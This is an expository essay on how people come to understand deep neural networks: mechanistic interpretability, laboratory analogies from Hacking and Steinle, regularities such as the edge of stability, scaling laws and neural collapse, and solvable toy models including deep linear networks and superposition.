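In *Understanding from Deep Learning Models in Context*, Shech and Tamir (2023) distinguish two kinds of detail among those that Sullivan calls irrelevant. The colour of the ink on an underground map never matters to a traveller, but the connections between stations are part of what the map is for, even if a particular traveller can ignore most of them. They also suggest that networks help us understand how features in the data are related, and that it is a mistake to expect causal explanations from them too. Sullivan replies that whether a detail matters always depends on what someone wants to understand. Even the programming language matters to someone who wants to know why the software fails. She also objects that medical researchers study relationships in data to learn about disease. On her view, a network suggests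 possible causes, which clinical trials or other research must then test.

According to Beisbart's *Digging deeper with deep learning?* (2025), someone who wants to understand an event through a network that predicts it needs an explanation that is at least roughly correct, good reason to accept it, and the ability to reason with it. His example is a set of 32 networks that predict the weather almost as well as a leading conventional model, although their makers used hardly any knowledge of the weather to build them. A forecaster who learns from them that a storm is coming does not thereby learn why. The networks would have to contain an explanation for that, and scientists typically don't know whether they do. Beisbart accepts that scientists can use a network in a longer investigation to find facts that help to explain something. This is mostly what Sullivan has in mind, so the two sides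 disagree mainly about how much to count as "understanding".

### A strange science

To find out whether a network contains an explanation, researchers have to investigate the opacity that Sullivan could set aside. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this investigation a "strange science". Natural scientists usually observe and experiment on physical things that nobody made, while formal scientists, such as mathematicians, prove things about abstract structures. A trained network is artificial, and it is also a formal object because it is a mathematical function, but the people who study it seldom prove theorems about it. They watch what it does, guess at a reason, then change something to test their guess. They usually explain its behaviour by features that do not correspond to single units or weights, so they must posit these features before looking for them, as physicists did with subatomic particles.

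Running a trained network is a calculation, which is some reason to doubt that it is an experiment. Everything the network does follows from its stored weights, whereas the result Hall and Rowland got with nickel did not follow from anything they had written down. But the weights depend on the photographs or text the network was trained on, and nobody can work out by thought alone what regularities that material produces. A researcher who predicts the effect of a change inside a network can be as wrong as Rowland was about nickel.

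Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that networks which generalise, or do well on inputs they were not trained on, contain implicit explanations of their own behaviour. This lets them distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. A description is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's activations at each layer. The counting description is behaviourally faithful to both exclusive-or networks when each input is 0 or 1, but explanatorily faithful only to the first. When both inputs are on, for example, the description gives a count of 2 and a correction signal of 1, while the second network's hidden units are both 0.

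They define mechanistic interpretability by four conditions that its explanations must meet:

| Condition | What the explanation must do | What this excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Model-level | Explain the network itself | The behaviour of the software around it, such as search tools |
| Ontic | Refer to things that are really in the network | Useful fictions and rules of thumb |
| Causal-mechanistic | Trace the steps from input to output without gaps | Correlations, purposes, or general laws on their own |
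| Falsifiable | Make predictions that could turn out wrong | Stories that would fit any result |

The first condition has a practical drawback, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge. People mostly use networks inside larger systems, and when several networks work together or use other software, the whole system may behave in ways that nobody could predict by studying one network. The second condition would exclude many of the idealised explanations that Potochnik and de Regt consider central to science. The third is compatible with the search for general laws, because a step-by-step account of one network can draw on a law about many. This resolves an apparent conflict with the companion paper by Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025). *Evaluating Explanations* counts an appeal to general laws as a virtue and urges researchers to look for universal principles of neural networks.

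### What would count against the conjecture

Looking for such explanations makes sense only if people could understand them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that they could, and call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, the principle holds that humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of a system with this kind of implicit knowledge, given enough time and good tools; in its weak form, that they can understand most of it. The conjecture would fail if networks depended heavily on "alien concepts", which affect what a network does but which nobody could translate into human terms. They offer no argument that the conjecture is true, and they leave the precise definition of its terms to later work.

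As it stands, the conjecture does poorly by their own requirement of falsifiability. If researchers fail to understand a network, a defender can always say that the right explanation has not been found yet. To test the conjecture, people would first have to agree on how exact an explanation must be. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote a maxim, named after the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob, that one can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision. Researchers could, for example, choose a hundred behaviours of a network and look for descriptions that predict each one correctly 95 per cent of the time. If the shortest descriptions they could find by any method they tried were nearly always about as long as the list of weights, this would be evidence against the weak form.

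Short descriptions would not settle the matter either, because they might use alien concepts. The best evidence for such a concept would be a feature that researchers can locate and alter, and whose effects a computer can predict, but that people cannot learn to recognise even after long training. In an intermediate case, a network might follow thousands of rules of thumb, each easy to grasp, with nothing more general behind them. Someone could check any one rule but could not keep them all in mind, and the conjecture leaves open whether that counts as understanding.

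*Evaluating Explanations* describes a case that bears indirectly on the conjecture. Two groups of researchers explained how a network performs the same mathematical task. Both explanations appeared valid, but the groups proposed inconsistent mechanisms. One of them may still be right, so the case does not refute the conjecture. But it suggests that people can produce a clear and plausible explanation of a network without finding out how it works, which makes any list of apparent successes weaker evidence that networks are understandable.

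### Borrowing strategies from the life sciences

In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Kästner and Crook propose that researchers study a complex network as biologists study an organism. They note that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had already treated parts of computer science as an empirical inquiry in 1976. Kästner and Crook are dissatisfied with methods that explain one output at a time, and give the example of CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with text. If someone stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. A method that highlights the important part of a picture would point to the label, but would not explain why it outweighed the fruit. Researchers who investigated CLIP's units found some that respond both to pictures of a thing and to written words for it, which explained the mistake and made it possible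 to predict others.

Kästner and Crook recommend four strategies from biology: breaking an ability down into simpler ones, finding the parts responsible for each, changing conditions systematically, and rebuilding the system from what one has learned. They illustrate these with work by Chris Olah and colleagues on InceptionV1, a network that classifies pictures. For each unit in the early layers, the researchers generated a picture that strongly activates it, and they sorted the units into families that respond to edges, lines, colour contrasts or curves. They then traced the connections of the curve units back to the input. Units that detect small edges feed into units for lines and early curves, which feed into the curve units. The circuit has about 50,000 weights, but a few sentences can describe what it does.

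The researchers also tested whether the units were only detecting a few familiar curved objects. They showed the network artificial curves with different colours and fills, and the units responded to all of them. One of the researchers then set the weights of a new circuit by hand, following their account of the original, and the new circuit responded to the same pictures in much the same way. This last result would be weak evidence alone, because the exclusive-or networks show that similar outputs can come from different workings. It is stronger here because the researchers had already traced the connections in the original. But their account covers only the first few layers of one network, and curves are an easy case because people already had the concept of a curve.

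The philosopher Florian Boge worries that we may lack the right concepts to describe what networks learn. Kästner and Crook answer that scientists often form new concepts when they need them. Ampère's concept of current supports their answer, though the history of science records successful attempts to form concepts better than failed ones. Another objection is that a network such as GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, is too large to examine. Kästner and Crook reply that nobody needs to examine the weights one by one, because the same patterns recur many times and a fairly abstract description is often enough.

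The objection that biologists still do not understand brains after decades of work seems more serious. Kästner and Crook give three reasons to expect more from the study of networks. Researchers know how a network was built and trained, they can alter any part of it exactly, and they can choose to build networks that are easier to investigate. The first two advantages already existed when Dudley said that he did not know how Deep Patient worked, so they are not enough to produce understanding.

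### Assumptions about the parts of a network

A biologist who breaks an organism down into parts has to decide what counts as a part. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) think that researchers who study neural networks often assume there is one correct way to divide a network into parts. They discuss sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks trained to rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a long list. The researcher chooses the list's length, and with a longer list a single feature often splits into narrower ones, as a feature for dogs might split into features for breeds. Many researchers take this as a sign that they have not yet found the true features, but Williams and colleagues suggest that there may be no single true list. Biologists describe the same animal in terms of organs, cells or molecules, depending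 on what they want to explain, and no level is the only real one.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi partly disagree. They accept that the best explanation for a particular person depends on that person's concepts and aims, but they hold that each network has a unique ideal explanation in terms of the structures it has learned. Even if Williams and colleagues are right, some descriptions are wrong. There may be several good ways to divide up a network, but each has to predict correctly what happens when somebody changes a part. Suppose someone applies the counting description to the second exclusive-or network and takes g1 to be the count. They would expect the network to give the wrong answer for x1 = 0 and x2 = 1 when g1 is fixed at 0, but it still outputs 1 because g2 produces that answer.

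Williams and colleagues also object to contrasting research on mechanisms with research on behaviour. A network's response to unusual inputs can be good evidence of how it works. For instance, if both inputs are 0.5, the first exclusive-or network outputs 1 and the second outputs 0, so one can tell them apart without looking inside. They also want researchers to separate two meanings of "feature", since it is possible to be right about one and wrong about the other. A feature can be the thing inside the network that carries information, which philosophers call the vehicle, or what the information is about, which they call the content. In the first exclusive-or network, the activation of h1 is the vehicle, and the number of inputs that are on is the content.

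### How networks compare with Hacking's laboratory

Hacking's claim that experimenters create phenomena fits trained networks easily, because people make them. In other ways, networks are unusual objects of experiment.

Researchers can record every activation, which weakens the comparison, because much of the work in the laboratory Hacking describes is building detectors and finding out whether to trust them. Hall had to consider whether the magnet was moving his needle directly, and nobody reading an activation from a computer's memory has a worry quite like that. But researchers face a similar problem when they analyse what they have recorded. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder assumes that only a few features are active at once and that they add together in a simple way. If these assumptions are false, the resulting list of features may be misleading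 even though the recorded activations are exact.

Networks also differ from laboratory objects in that they can be copied exactly. Hacking thought stabilising an effect was a hard-won achievement. Two Toronto laboratories needed skill and equipment to make condensates, whereas a second group of researchers can download a network and get the same activations, apart from small rounding differences. Repeating the experiment therefore guards against mistakes in the first group's work, but it provides no evidence about any other network. If researchers train ten networks from different random starting weights and find the same circuit in all of them, they have stabilised something in a sense closer to Hacking's. The comparison with laboratory science works better when researchers are studying a way of training networks rather than one particular network.

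The ease of intervening strengthens the comparison. Hacking wanted philosophers to pay attention to what experimenters do to things, and researchers can change any activation or weight in a network, at any step, and then undo the change. Exploratory experiments in Steinle's sense are also much faster, since one person can vary thousands of conditions in an afternoon. The number of possible combinations is still a problem. Changing the weights of the curve circuit one at a time would take about 50,000 trials, but changing every pair would take about 1.25 billion, so researchers need some idea of where to look, as Hall did. What an altered activation shows about the network's normal workings is a separate question.

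The last difference, which weakens the comparison most, is that developers keep releasing new networks. Hall's figure for silver still agrees with the modern one because silver has not changed since 1881. Hacking's physicists could build an electron source because what others had learned about electrons was also true of theirs. A researcher who has worked out a circuit in one network cannot assume that the next one contains it. Kästner and Crook respond to the objection that developers will always be ahead of the people who study their networks. They argue that many findings should carry over, because developers increasingly use similar architectures and there may be only a few efficient ways to perform a complex task. This hope is reasonable, but researchers have to check it for each finding. Kästner and Crook also suggest that governments could require some explanation of a network's mechanisms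 before anyone uses it where mistakes are dangerous, which would give researchers more time. A saved network does not change, so people can keep experimenting with it for as long as whoever holds the weights allows them to.

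## Which regularities in neural networks did experiment find before theory?

Some regularities recur in almost every network trained in a similar way, although a circuit found in one network may be missing from the next. Simon and colleagues compare these regularities with the laws of Kepler, Boyle and Ohm, which scientists found by measurement and only later derived from deeper principles. The regularities in networks concern totals or averages over many weights or examples, such as the loss. Simon and colleagues also warn that most such quantities follow no simple law, or appear to follow none until someone plots them against the right variable. The three regularities below are therefore successes from a much larger number of attempts.

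### The edge of stability

The slope of the loss, which gradient descent uses to adjust each weight, changes as the weight moves, and the curvature measures how fast. In a network with many weights, the loss curves by different amounts in different directions, and researchers call the largest of these curvatures the sharpness. (In mathematical terms, it is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the table of the loss's second derivatives.)

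A single weight w is enough to show why sharpness matters. Suppose the loss is ½aw², a bowl with its lowest point at w = 0 and curvature a. Then w is also the error, meaning the distance from the best value. The slope is aw, so with a learning rate η each step gives

new w = w − ηaw = (1 − ηa) × w

Each step therefore multiplies the error by 1 − ηa. The error shrinks if this number lies between −1 and 1, which for a positive curvature means that a is less than 2/η. With a learning rate of 0.1 the threshold is 20. A curvature of 19 gives a multiplier of −0.9, and a curvature of 21 gives −1.1:

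| Step | Error with curvature 19 | Error with curvature 21 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −0.9 | −1.1 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 1.21 |
| 3 | −0.729 | −1.331 |
| 10 | 0.349 | 2.594 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 117 |

In both cases the weight jumps from one side of the bowl to the other, but above the threshold it lands further up each time.

In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues trained three kinds of network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs, using several learning rates. They used full-batch training, which calculates every step from the whole collection, although engineers normally use a small random batch for each step. The sharpness rose until it reached about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then hovered at or just above that value. The plateau would be near 20 for a learning rate of 0.1 and near 100 for a rate of 0.02. The loss went up and down from one step to the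 next but kept falling over longer stretches. Cohen's group named this regime the *edge of stability*.

The derivation with the bowl is much older than this experiment, but it did not predict the result. It does not explain why the sharpness rises, and someone who relied on it would have expected training to fail soon after the sharpness passed 2/η, as in the right-hand column of the table.

Theorists have since explained the plateau much better than the rise. The curvature of a real loss changes from place to place, unlike that of an exact bowl. Several groups worked out how this could stop the oscillations from growing, and in 2022 Alex Damian and colleagues gave a general account. In a simple example, the loss is ½yx², where x and y are weights, so y is the curvature in the direction of x. The slope with respect to y is ½x², so each step lowers y by η × ½x², and the curvature falls faster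 when the swings in x are wider.

Starting from x = 1 and y = 21, with a learning rate of η = 0.1, the swings in x grow for ten steps, to about 1.82. By then y has fallen to 19.92, below the threshold of 2/η = 20, and the swings begin to shrink. In a real network, something keeps pushing the sharpness back up, so it stays close to 2/η.

In 2025, Cohen and other colleagues extended this work by describing training as a smooth average path with oscillations on top. They derived an equation for the smooth part that includes a penalty on curvature. According to Simon and colleagues, who include Cohen, its predictions closely match the paths that the weights of realistic networks take in full-batch training, and the method works for several training rules besides plain gradient descent. Theorists have proved that sharpness rises in deep linear networks, which lack the max(0, z) step or anything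 like it, but nobody has a quantitative explanation of why it rises in ordinary networks.

Under Steinle's guidelines, exploratory experimenters determine which conditions are indispensable to an effect and which only modify it. Cohen's group did well by this standard in 2021. Changing the architecture left the plateau in sharpness where it was, while changing the learning rate η moved it in proportion to 1/η. Sharpness times learning rate was therefore always about 2, much as the last column of Hall's table was nearly constant. But the rule depends on full-batch training. Other experiments found that smaller batches lead to lower curvature, so one should not expect sharpness to level off at 2/η in the minibatch training most engineers use. The research was also informed by theory, because people had no reason to compare sharpness with 2/η unless they knew that gradient descent on a quadratic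 bowl becomes unstable above that value.

### Scaling laws

The second regularity concerns how good a network becomes, measured by its loss on examples it was not trained on. One might expect this to depend on hundreds of choices in a complicated way. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, reported that for networks trained to predict text it depends mainly on three quantities: the number of weights, the amount of training text and the amount of computation. For the number of weights N, as long as the other two are plentiful, they gave the formula

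loss = (Nc / N)^0.076

where Nc is a constant. This is a power law, and 0.076 is its exponent. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.949, so the loss falls by 5 per cent. The constant cancels out, which means that the next doubling brings another 5 per cent, and so does the one after that. Halving the loss would take about 9,000 times as many weights. The exponents for text and computation in 2020 were about 0.095 and 0.050.

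This was also good exploratory work by Steinle's guidelines. Kaplan's group varied the size of their networks over a very wide range and also varied their shape. Within limits, a deep, narrow network had nearly the same loss as a shallow, wide one with the same number of weights, so shape only modified the effect.

Kaplan's group concluded that someone with ten times as much computation should make the network about 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind repeated the study and found that both should grow by the same factor, about 3.2. Hoffmann's group thought the difference arose because Kaplan's group had lowered the learning rate on the same schedule in every run, regardless of the run's length. Two later studies attributed the difference to other details, including which weights Kaplan's group had counted. The general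 form of the law held up, but the practical advice had depended on conditions that Kaplan's group varied too little.

Researchers have not agreed on a theory of why the loss falls as a power law. Simon and colleagues list several proposals, most of which are based on properties of the data. One proposal is that text requires many separate skills and that a network learns the most common ones first. If the kth most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/k^1.076, then a network that has learned the first n skills has a remaining loss proportional to 1/n^0.076. This is a power law, but its exponent comes from the assumed frequencies, so researchers would have to measure how often text requires each skill before the exponent counted as a prediction. Other recent work suggests that the exponents also depend on the architecture and the training rule. There has been some progress,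 but in April 2026 Simon and colleagues wrote that no framework could robustly predict the exponents in realistic settings from the data and the architecture.

### The loss record of 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI released a record that seems at first to break this regularity. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), reports the loss of the company's networks after pretraining, the stage in which a network learns to predict text. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate the loss. If a network is given the words "I really like" and the next word is "chocolate", the loss for that word is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network assigned to it. A probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.25 gives 1.39. The loss for a text is the average over all its tokens (words or pieces of words).

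Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the record for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The record covers 13 networks since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which OpenAI had kept out of their training. Cotra and colleagues fitted two straight lines, which show the loss falling by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The geometric mean of the probabilities that a network gave to the correct next token grew by about 2 per cent a year before the change and 17 per cent a year after it.

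The ratio is sensitive to how the trend is fitted, because the earlier slope is so small. The speed-up would be fourfold if the loss had been falling by 0.039 a year before 2026, and tenfold if it had been falling by 0.016. METR gives the same range for different fitting methods, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on a Swedish news site.

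None of this contradicts the 2020 law, which relates loss to computation, amount of training text and model size, while OpenAI's chart relates loss to the date. Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against computation. If computation grows by the same factor every year and nothing else changes, the law implies that loss falls by the same percentage every year. To make loss fall seven times as fast, a company that had been doubling its computation each year would have to multiply it by 2^7, or 128, each year instead, or change something that is held fixed in the law.

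In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small networks with combinations of the public training recipes and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. With computation fixed at 10^19 operations, the improvement in text over those years helped as much as a 12-fold increase in computation, and the improvement in recipes helped as much as a 3.7-fold increase. They had to compare the networks by their answers to test questions because the training text differed. Their networks were far smaller than OpenAI's, so the numbers may not carry over. But a company that improves its data moves to a different scaling curve, and the size of that shift cannot be predicted from the exponent measured on the old curve.

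In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a pseudonymous contributor to the forum LessWrong, thinks that something like this explains most of the break. In this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years. When it solved the problem, around March 2026, it applied two years of accumulated research at once and then used computing power that was already available. This fits the date of the break well. It also suggests that the years before 2026 were unusually slow, in which case "seven times faster" compares a period of catching up with a period of stalled progress. But gw presents this as the default explanation without claiming to know that it is true, and only OpenAI has the computation and data figures that could settle the matter.

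Part of the shape might come from the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a concern that OpenAI did not correct for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how its networks divide text into tokens. If a network's losses over a passage add up to 50, the average loss per token is 0.5 when the passage is divided into 100 tokens, but 0.625 when it is divided into 80. An uncorrected change would have hidden some of the progress before 2026 and made the early line too flat, but it would not produce a steep fall in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord also worries that the shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, though he notes that the sample of code is small, as OpenAI admits.

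A lower loss does not translate directly into ability at tasks, either. According to Techkoll, two indices that combine many tests of networks' abilities show no break at the same point. Kaplan, the 2020 study's lead author, later co-founded the AI company Anthropic and is now its chief science officer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) released Anthropic's own loss curve and pointed out that pretraining loss takes no account of the next stage, reinforcement learning, in which networks learn to solve problems and write code. Anthropic's curve also seems to fall faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than in OpenAI's, and the two companies used different texts.

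The law must also fail eventually. No network can predict the next word of every text with certainty, so prediction error has a floor above zero, and near that floor the formula above would predict improvements that cannot happen. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that Pachocki lists the floor's unknown value among the difficulties with his measure.

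The record of 13 networks would be a poor exploratory experiment in Steinle's sense, because OpenAI was trying to build better products and presumably changed the size, the data and the training recipe together from one network to the next. In 2020, by contrast, Kaplan's group trained many networks that differed in one respect at a time. The record is good evidence that pretraining sped up, but it cannot show which change was responsible.

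### Neural collapse

Vardan Papyan, X. Y. Han and David Donoho described the third regularity in 2020. They studied classifiers, networks that sort images into a fixed number of classes, and kept training them after they classified every training image correctly. During this further training, the last hidden layer's activations for images of the same class became almost identical, and the class averages moved into a regular pattern. Papyan and his colleagues found this in three kinds of network and seven image datasets, and called it *neural collapse*.

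The pattern is a regular simplex, in which every point is equally far from every other. With three classes it is an equilateral triangle, and with four it is a regular tetrahedron. To find the angle between two classes as seen from the centre, draw an arrow of length 1 from the centre to each of the C class averages. The arrows add up to zero. The squared length of their sum is also C, from each arrow multiplied by itself, plus C(C − 1) times the cosine of the angle φ between two arrows, from all the pairs. So

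cos φ = −1/(C − 1)

| Number of classes | Angle between any two |
|---|---|
| 2 | 180° |
| 3 | 120° |
| 4 | 109.5° |
| 10 | 96.4° |

No other arrangement spreads the arrows further apart on average, because a squared length cannot be negative, so the average cosine cannot be lower than this.

In 2021 Zhihui Zhu and colleagues showed mathematically why a network would end up there. They assumed that the loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, as in the example with "chocolate", and that training includes a small amount of weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights from growing large. Cross-entropy never quite reaches zero, so training can always lower it by pushing the classes further apart, even when the network makes no mistakes. Because weight decay limits the size of the weights, the best way to keep the classes apart is to point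 them in directions that are as different as possible, which produces the simplex.

Their proof leaves out the pictures and treats the activations of the last hidden layer as numbers that training can set freely, as if the earlier layers could turn any picture into any activations. This is a drastic idealisation, but it helps to explain why such different networks and pictures give the same pattern, which is what Batterman and Rice ask of a minimal model. The argument also implies that a large network would form the same simplex if it memorised random labels for the pictures, so a neat simplex is no evidence that the network has learned anything useful about them.

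Of the three cases, this one comes closest to Steinle's account of forming concepts. Researchers had not previously described the end of training by the shape that the class averages make, and doing so gave them a short description that fit every network in the study. Papyan and his colleagues were less thorough about finding indispensable conditions. For example, their classes were of equal size, and Cong Fang and colleagues showed in 2021 that when some classes have far more examples than others, the small classes can end up pointing in nearly the same direction, which destroys the simplex. Researchers also needed a proof to single out the loss and weight decay, whereas Ampère had found by experiment that his needle needed a closed circuit.

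The earlier layers show a similar pattern, which theory has hardly explained. Classes become better separated with each layer, often by a regular amount. Hangfeng He and Weijie Su reported in 2025 that in large networks that predict text, each layer reduces a measure of the prediction error by roughly the same factor. A model from 2025 reproduces how classes separate across the layers of classifiers, but only qualitatively.

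### Which phenomena are worth explaining

Some surprising effects may not deserve the amount of research they attract. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, argue that several of the best-known ones seldom arise in practice. In *double descent*, a network's error on new examples falls as the number of weights increases, then rises, as statisticians would expect, and then falls again. But standard precautions against overfitting generally remove the rise. *Grokking*, in which a network fits its training examples long before it can handle new ones, occurs mostly in small networks trained on artificial tasks.

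Their third example is the lottery ticket hypothesis of 2019, which says that a large untrained network contains a much smaller one that could learn the task equally well by itself. The evidence for this is good, and it seemed that networks could be trained with much less computation as a result. But the original way to find the small network was to train the large one first, which saves no computation, and later attempts to find it in advance have had little success. Jonathan Frankle, who proposed the hypothesis, has since said that he doesn't think people should be working on it. The papers that introduced these three effects had more than 7,000 citations between them by June 2025.

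Jeffares and van der Schaar mainly object to explanations that fit one effect and nothing else. To illustrate this with an absurd case, they took one example of double descent and one of grokking, rounded the weights to whole numbers, and counted the primes. The count closely tracked the network's performance on new examples, but nobody would try to improve a network by changing that count. At the other extreme, the equations and weights explain every effect perfectly, step by step, but they find this equally unhelpful because it gives no general principle. They want researchers to use odd effects to test broad theories, as double descent tested the old belief that a network with too many weights must do worse on new examples.

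Jeffares and van der Schaar advise researchers choosing what to study to ask whether an explanation is likely to be useful beyond the case it was made for. They also want researchers to record the exact setting in which an effect occurs, including the kind of data, the architecture and the training rule, and to measure what makes the effect stronger or weaker. Their advice is close to Steinle's guidelines, and they would like journals and conferences to reward such exploratory studies for their own sake.

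Scaling laws easily meet their test, since companies use them to decide how large a network to train. The plateau at exactly 2/η is arguably of little practical importance, because full-batch training is rare. But its explanation, that oscillations push the weights towards regions of lower curvature, also bears on ordinary training with small batches, so it is the kind of result they recommend. Neural collapse is harder to classify, because engineers do train image classifiers until they make no mistakes on the training images, but large networks that predict text never come near that point.

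One objection to their advice is that nobody can tell in advance which explanations will be useful. Jeffares and van der Schaar reply that such estimates are noisy but better than chance, and that funding bodies routinely rely on them. Their advice is a fair way to divide up effort, but it works less well as a measure of understanding. Hall could not have defended his 1879 experiment with gold leaf by pointing to an application. Engineers now put Hall sensors in cars and phones, but he would have understood just as much about currents if they never had.

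Jeffares and van der Schaar themselves point out an advantage of effects that seldom arise in practice. Researchers usually reduce these effects to the simplest setting in which they occur, so people without a large company's computers can study them, and the networks are often simple enough to analyse mathematically.

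## What can small, solvable networks show about large ones?

Some networks are simple enough that researchers can derive their behavior instead of only measuring it. Physicists use the pendulum and the hydrogen atom in much the same way. But a real pendulum is much like the ideal one, whereas a network with two weights seems to have very little in common with one that has hundreds of billions. Three kinds of simplified network have shaped much of the research on large ones, and each leaves out something different.

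### Deep linear networks

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out the course of learning in deep linear networks, which lack the max(0, z) step. The smallest case has one input x, one hidden unit and one output. If the two weights are a and b, the output is abx. Suppose that the right output is always s* times x. The network has then learned a strength s = ab, and training has to bring s up to s*. With inputs of average squared size 1, the loss is

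loss = ½(s* − ab)²

When the steps of gradient descent are very small, the weights change almost continuously, at the rates

da/dt = b(s* − s)

db/dt = a(s* − s)

where t is the number of steps times the learning rate. Since s is the product of a and b, it changes at the rate

ds/dt = a × db/dt + b × da/dt = (a² + b²)(s* − s)

If the weights start out balanced, meaning that a = b, they change at the same rate and stay balanced. Then a² + b² equals 2ab, which is 2s, and so

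ds/dt = 2s(s* − s)

Learning is slow at first because s is small, and slow at the end because s* − s is small. Solving the equation gives the time at which s, starting from s0, reaches half of s*:

t = ln((s* − s0)/s0) / (2s*)

With s0 = 0.001, a pattern of strength 3 gets halfway at t = 8.006/6, or about 1.33, and a pattern of strength 1 gets there at t = 6.907/2, or about 3.45.

A wider network can learn many patterns at once. A pattern here is a combination of inputs that goes with a combination of outputs, and its strength measures how closely the two go together in the training examples. If the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, and the starting weights line up with the patterns, each pattern follows its own copy of the equation:

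| t | Learned strength of pattern 3 | Learned strength of pattern 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.007 |
| 2 | 2.95 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 3.00 | 0.96 |

At t = 2 the network has almost finished learning one pattern and has hardly begun the other. Learning therefore comes in stages, although the training rule never changes. The second layer causes these stages. With a single weight w in place of a and b, the rate would be s* − w, and both patterns would be half learned at about t = 0.69.

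A stack of linear layers can compute only what a single linear layer can, so adding layers does not let a linear network compute exclusive-or, for example. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) describes deep linear networks as a way to study how depth alone affects learning.

Saxe and his colleagues also tested cases where some of their assumptions fail, using a task with 32 items arranged in a branching tree, like species, and 1,000 properties for each item. Linear networks that started from small random weights stayed close to the formula's predictions. So did a network with a nonlinear step, though they warned that this probably depended on the task. They also derived a way of choosing starting weights that lets very deep linear networks learn without a delay that grows with depth. Under certain conditions, it also helped training signals pass through deep nonlinear networks.

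The evidence for large networks is looser. Simon and colleagues report that ordinary networks often learn simpler functions before more complex ones, and that small starting weights, greater depth and weight decay all strengthen this kind of tendency. But the text that a large network learns from isn't divided into independent patterns of known strength, so nobody can put numbers into the formula and check the times it predicts. Deep linear networks therefore show how stages could arise in a large network, but not that any particular stage arose this way. The equation still shows that a sudden improvement need not mean that something about the network's training changed.

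### Superposition

Researchers who look inside networks often find single units that respond to several unrelated things, though they disagree about how common this is. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied a possible reason: a network may store more features than it has dimensions (separate activations to store them in). They called this *superposition*.

Their smallest example has two features, x1 and x2, and a single hidden activation h. The network has to reproduce both features from h. One way is to give them opposite signs:

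h = x1 − x2

output 1 = max(0, h)

output 2 = max(0, −h)

| x1 | x2 | h | Output 1 | Output 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

The outputs are exactly right unless both features are active. The network could instead store x1 perfectly, ignore x2 and always guess x2's average value. Suppose that each feature is active with probability p, independently of the other, and that an active feature is equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1. The average squared error is then p²/3 for sharing and p/3 − p²/4 for ignoring x2. If each feature is active a tenth of the time, sharing has an error of 0.0033, against 0.0308 for ignoring x2. If both are always active, sharing has four times the error of ignoring x2. The two errors are equal at p = 4/7.

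The max(0, z) step is essential because without it, an x1 of 0.8 would also produce −0.8 at the other output. Elhage and her colleagues adapted the analysis by Saxe's group to show that a linear network never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions.

They then trained networks with five features of differing importance and two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was inactive 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, in two opposite pairs. At 90 per cent it stored all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon. A network with more dimensions has room for far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

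In this experiment the researchers chose the features, made them independent, and mostly trained the network only to reproduce them. In a large network nobody has a list of the features, and the network has to compute with them. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and suspected that shapes such as the pentagon were partly specific to the toy model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, likewise treats the diagram of when superposition occurs as a conceptual map, not a theorem about every layer of every network.

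Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, took a nearly identical toy and derived something that they could measure in large networks. They varied the number of dimensions, m. When superposition is weak, the toy stores only the most common features, and its loss depends on how often the missing ones occur. If the kth most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/k^α, the loss falls as 1/m^(α − 1), which is the same arithmetic as in the proposal that networks learn the most common skills first. When superposition is strong, the toy stores every feature and the loss comes from overlap. Two random directions in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so doubling m halves the loss, for a wide range of frequencies. (*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes a case in between, in which features overlap and the network still drops some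 of them.)

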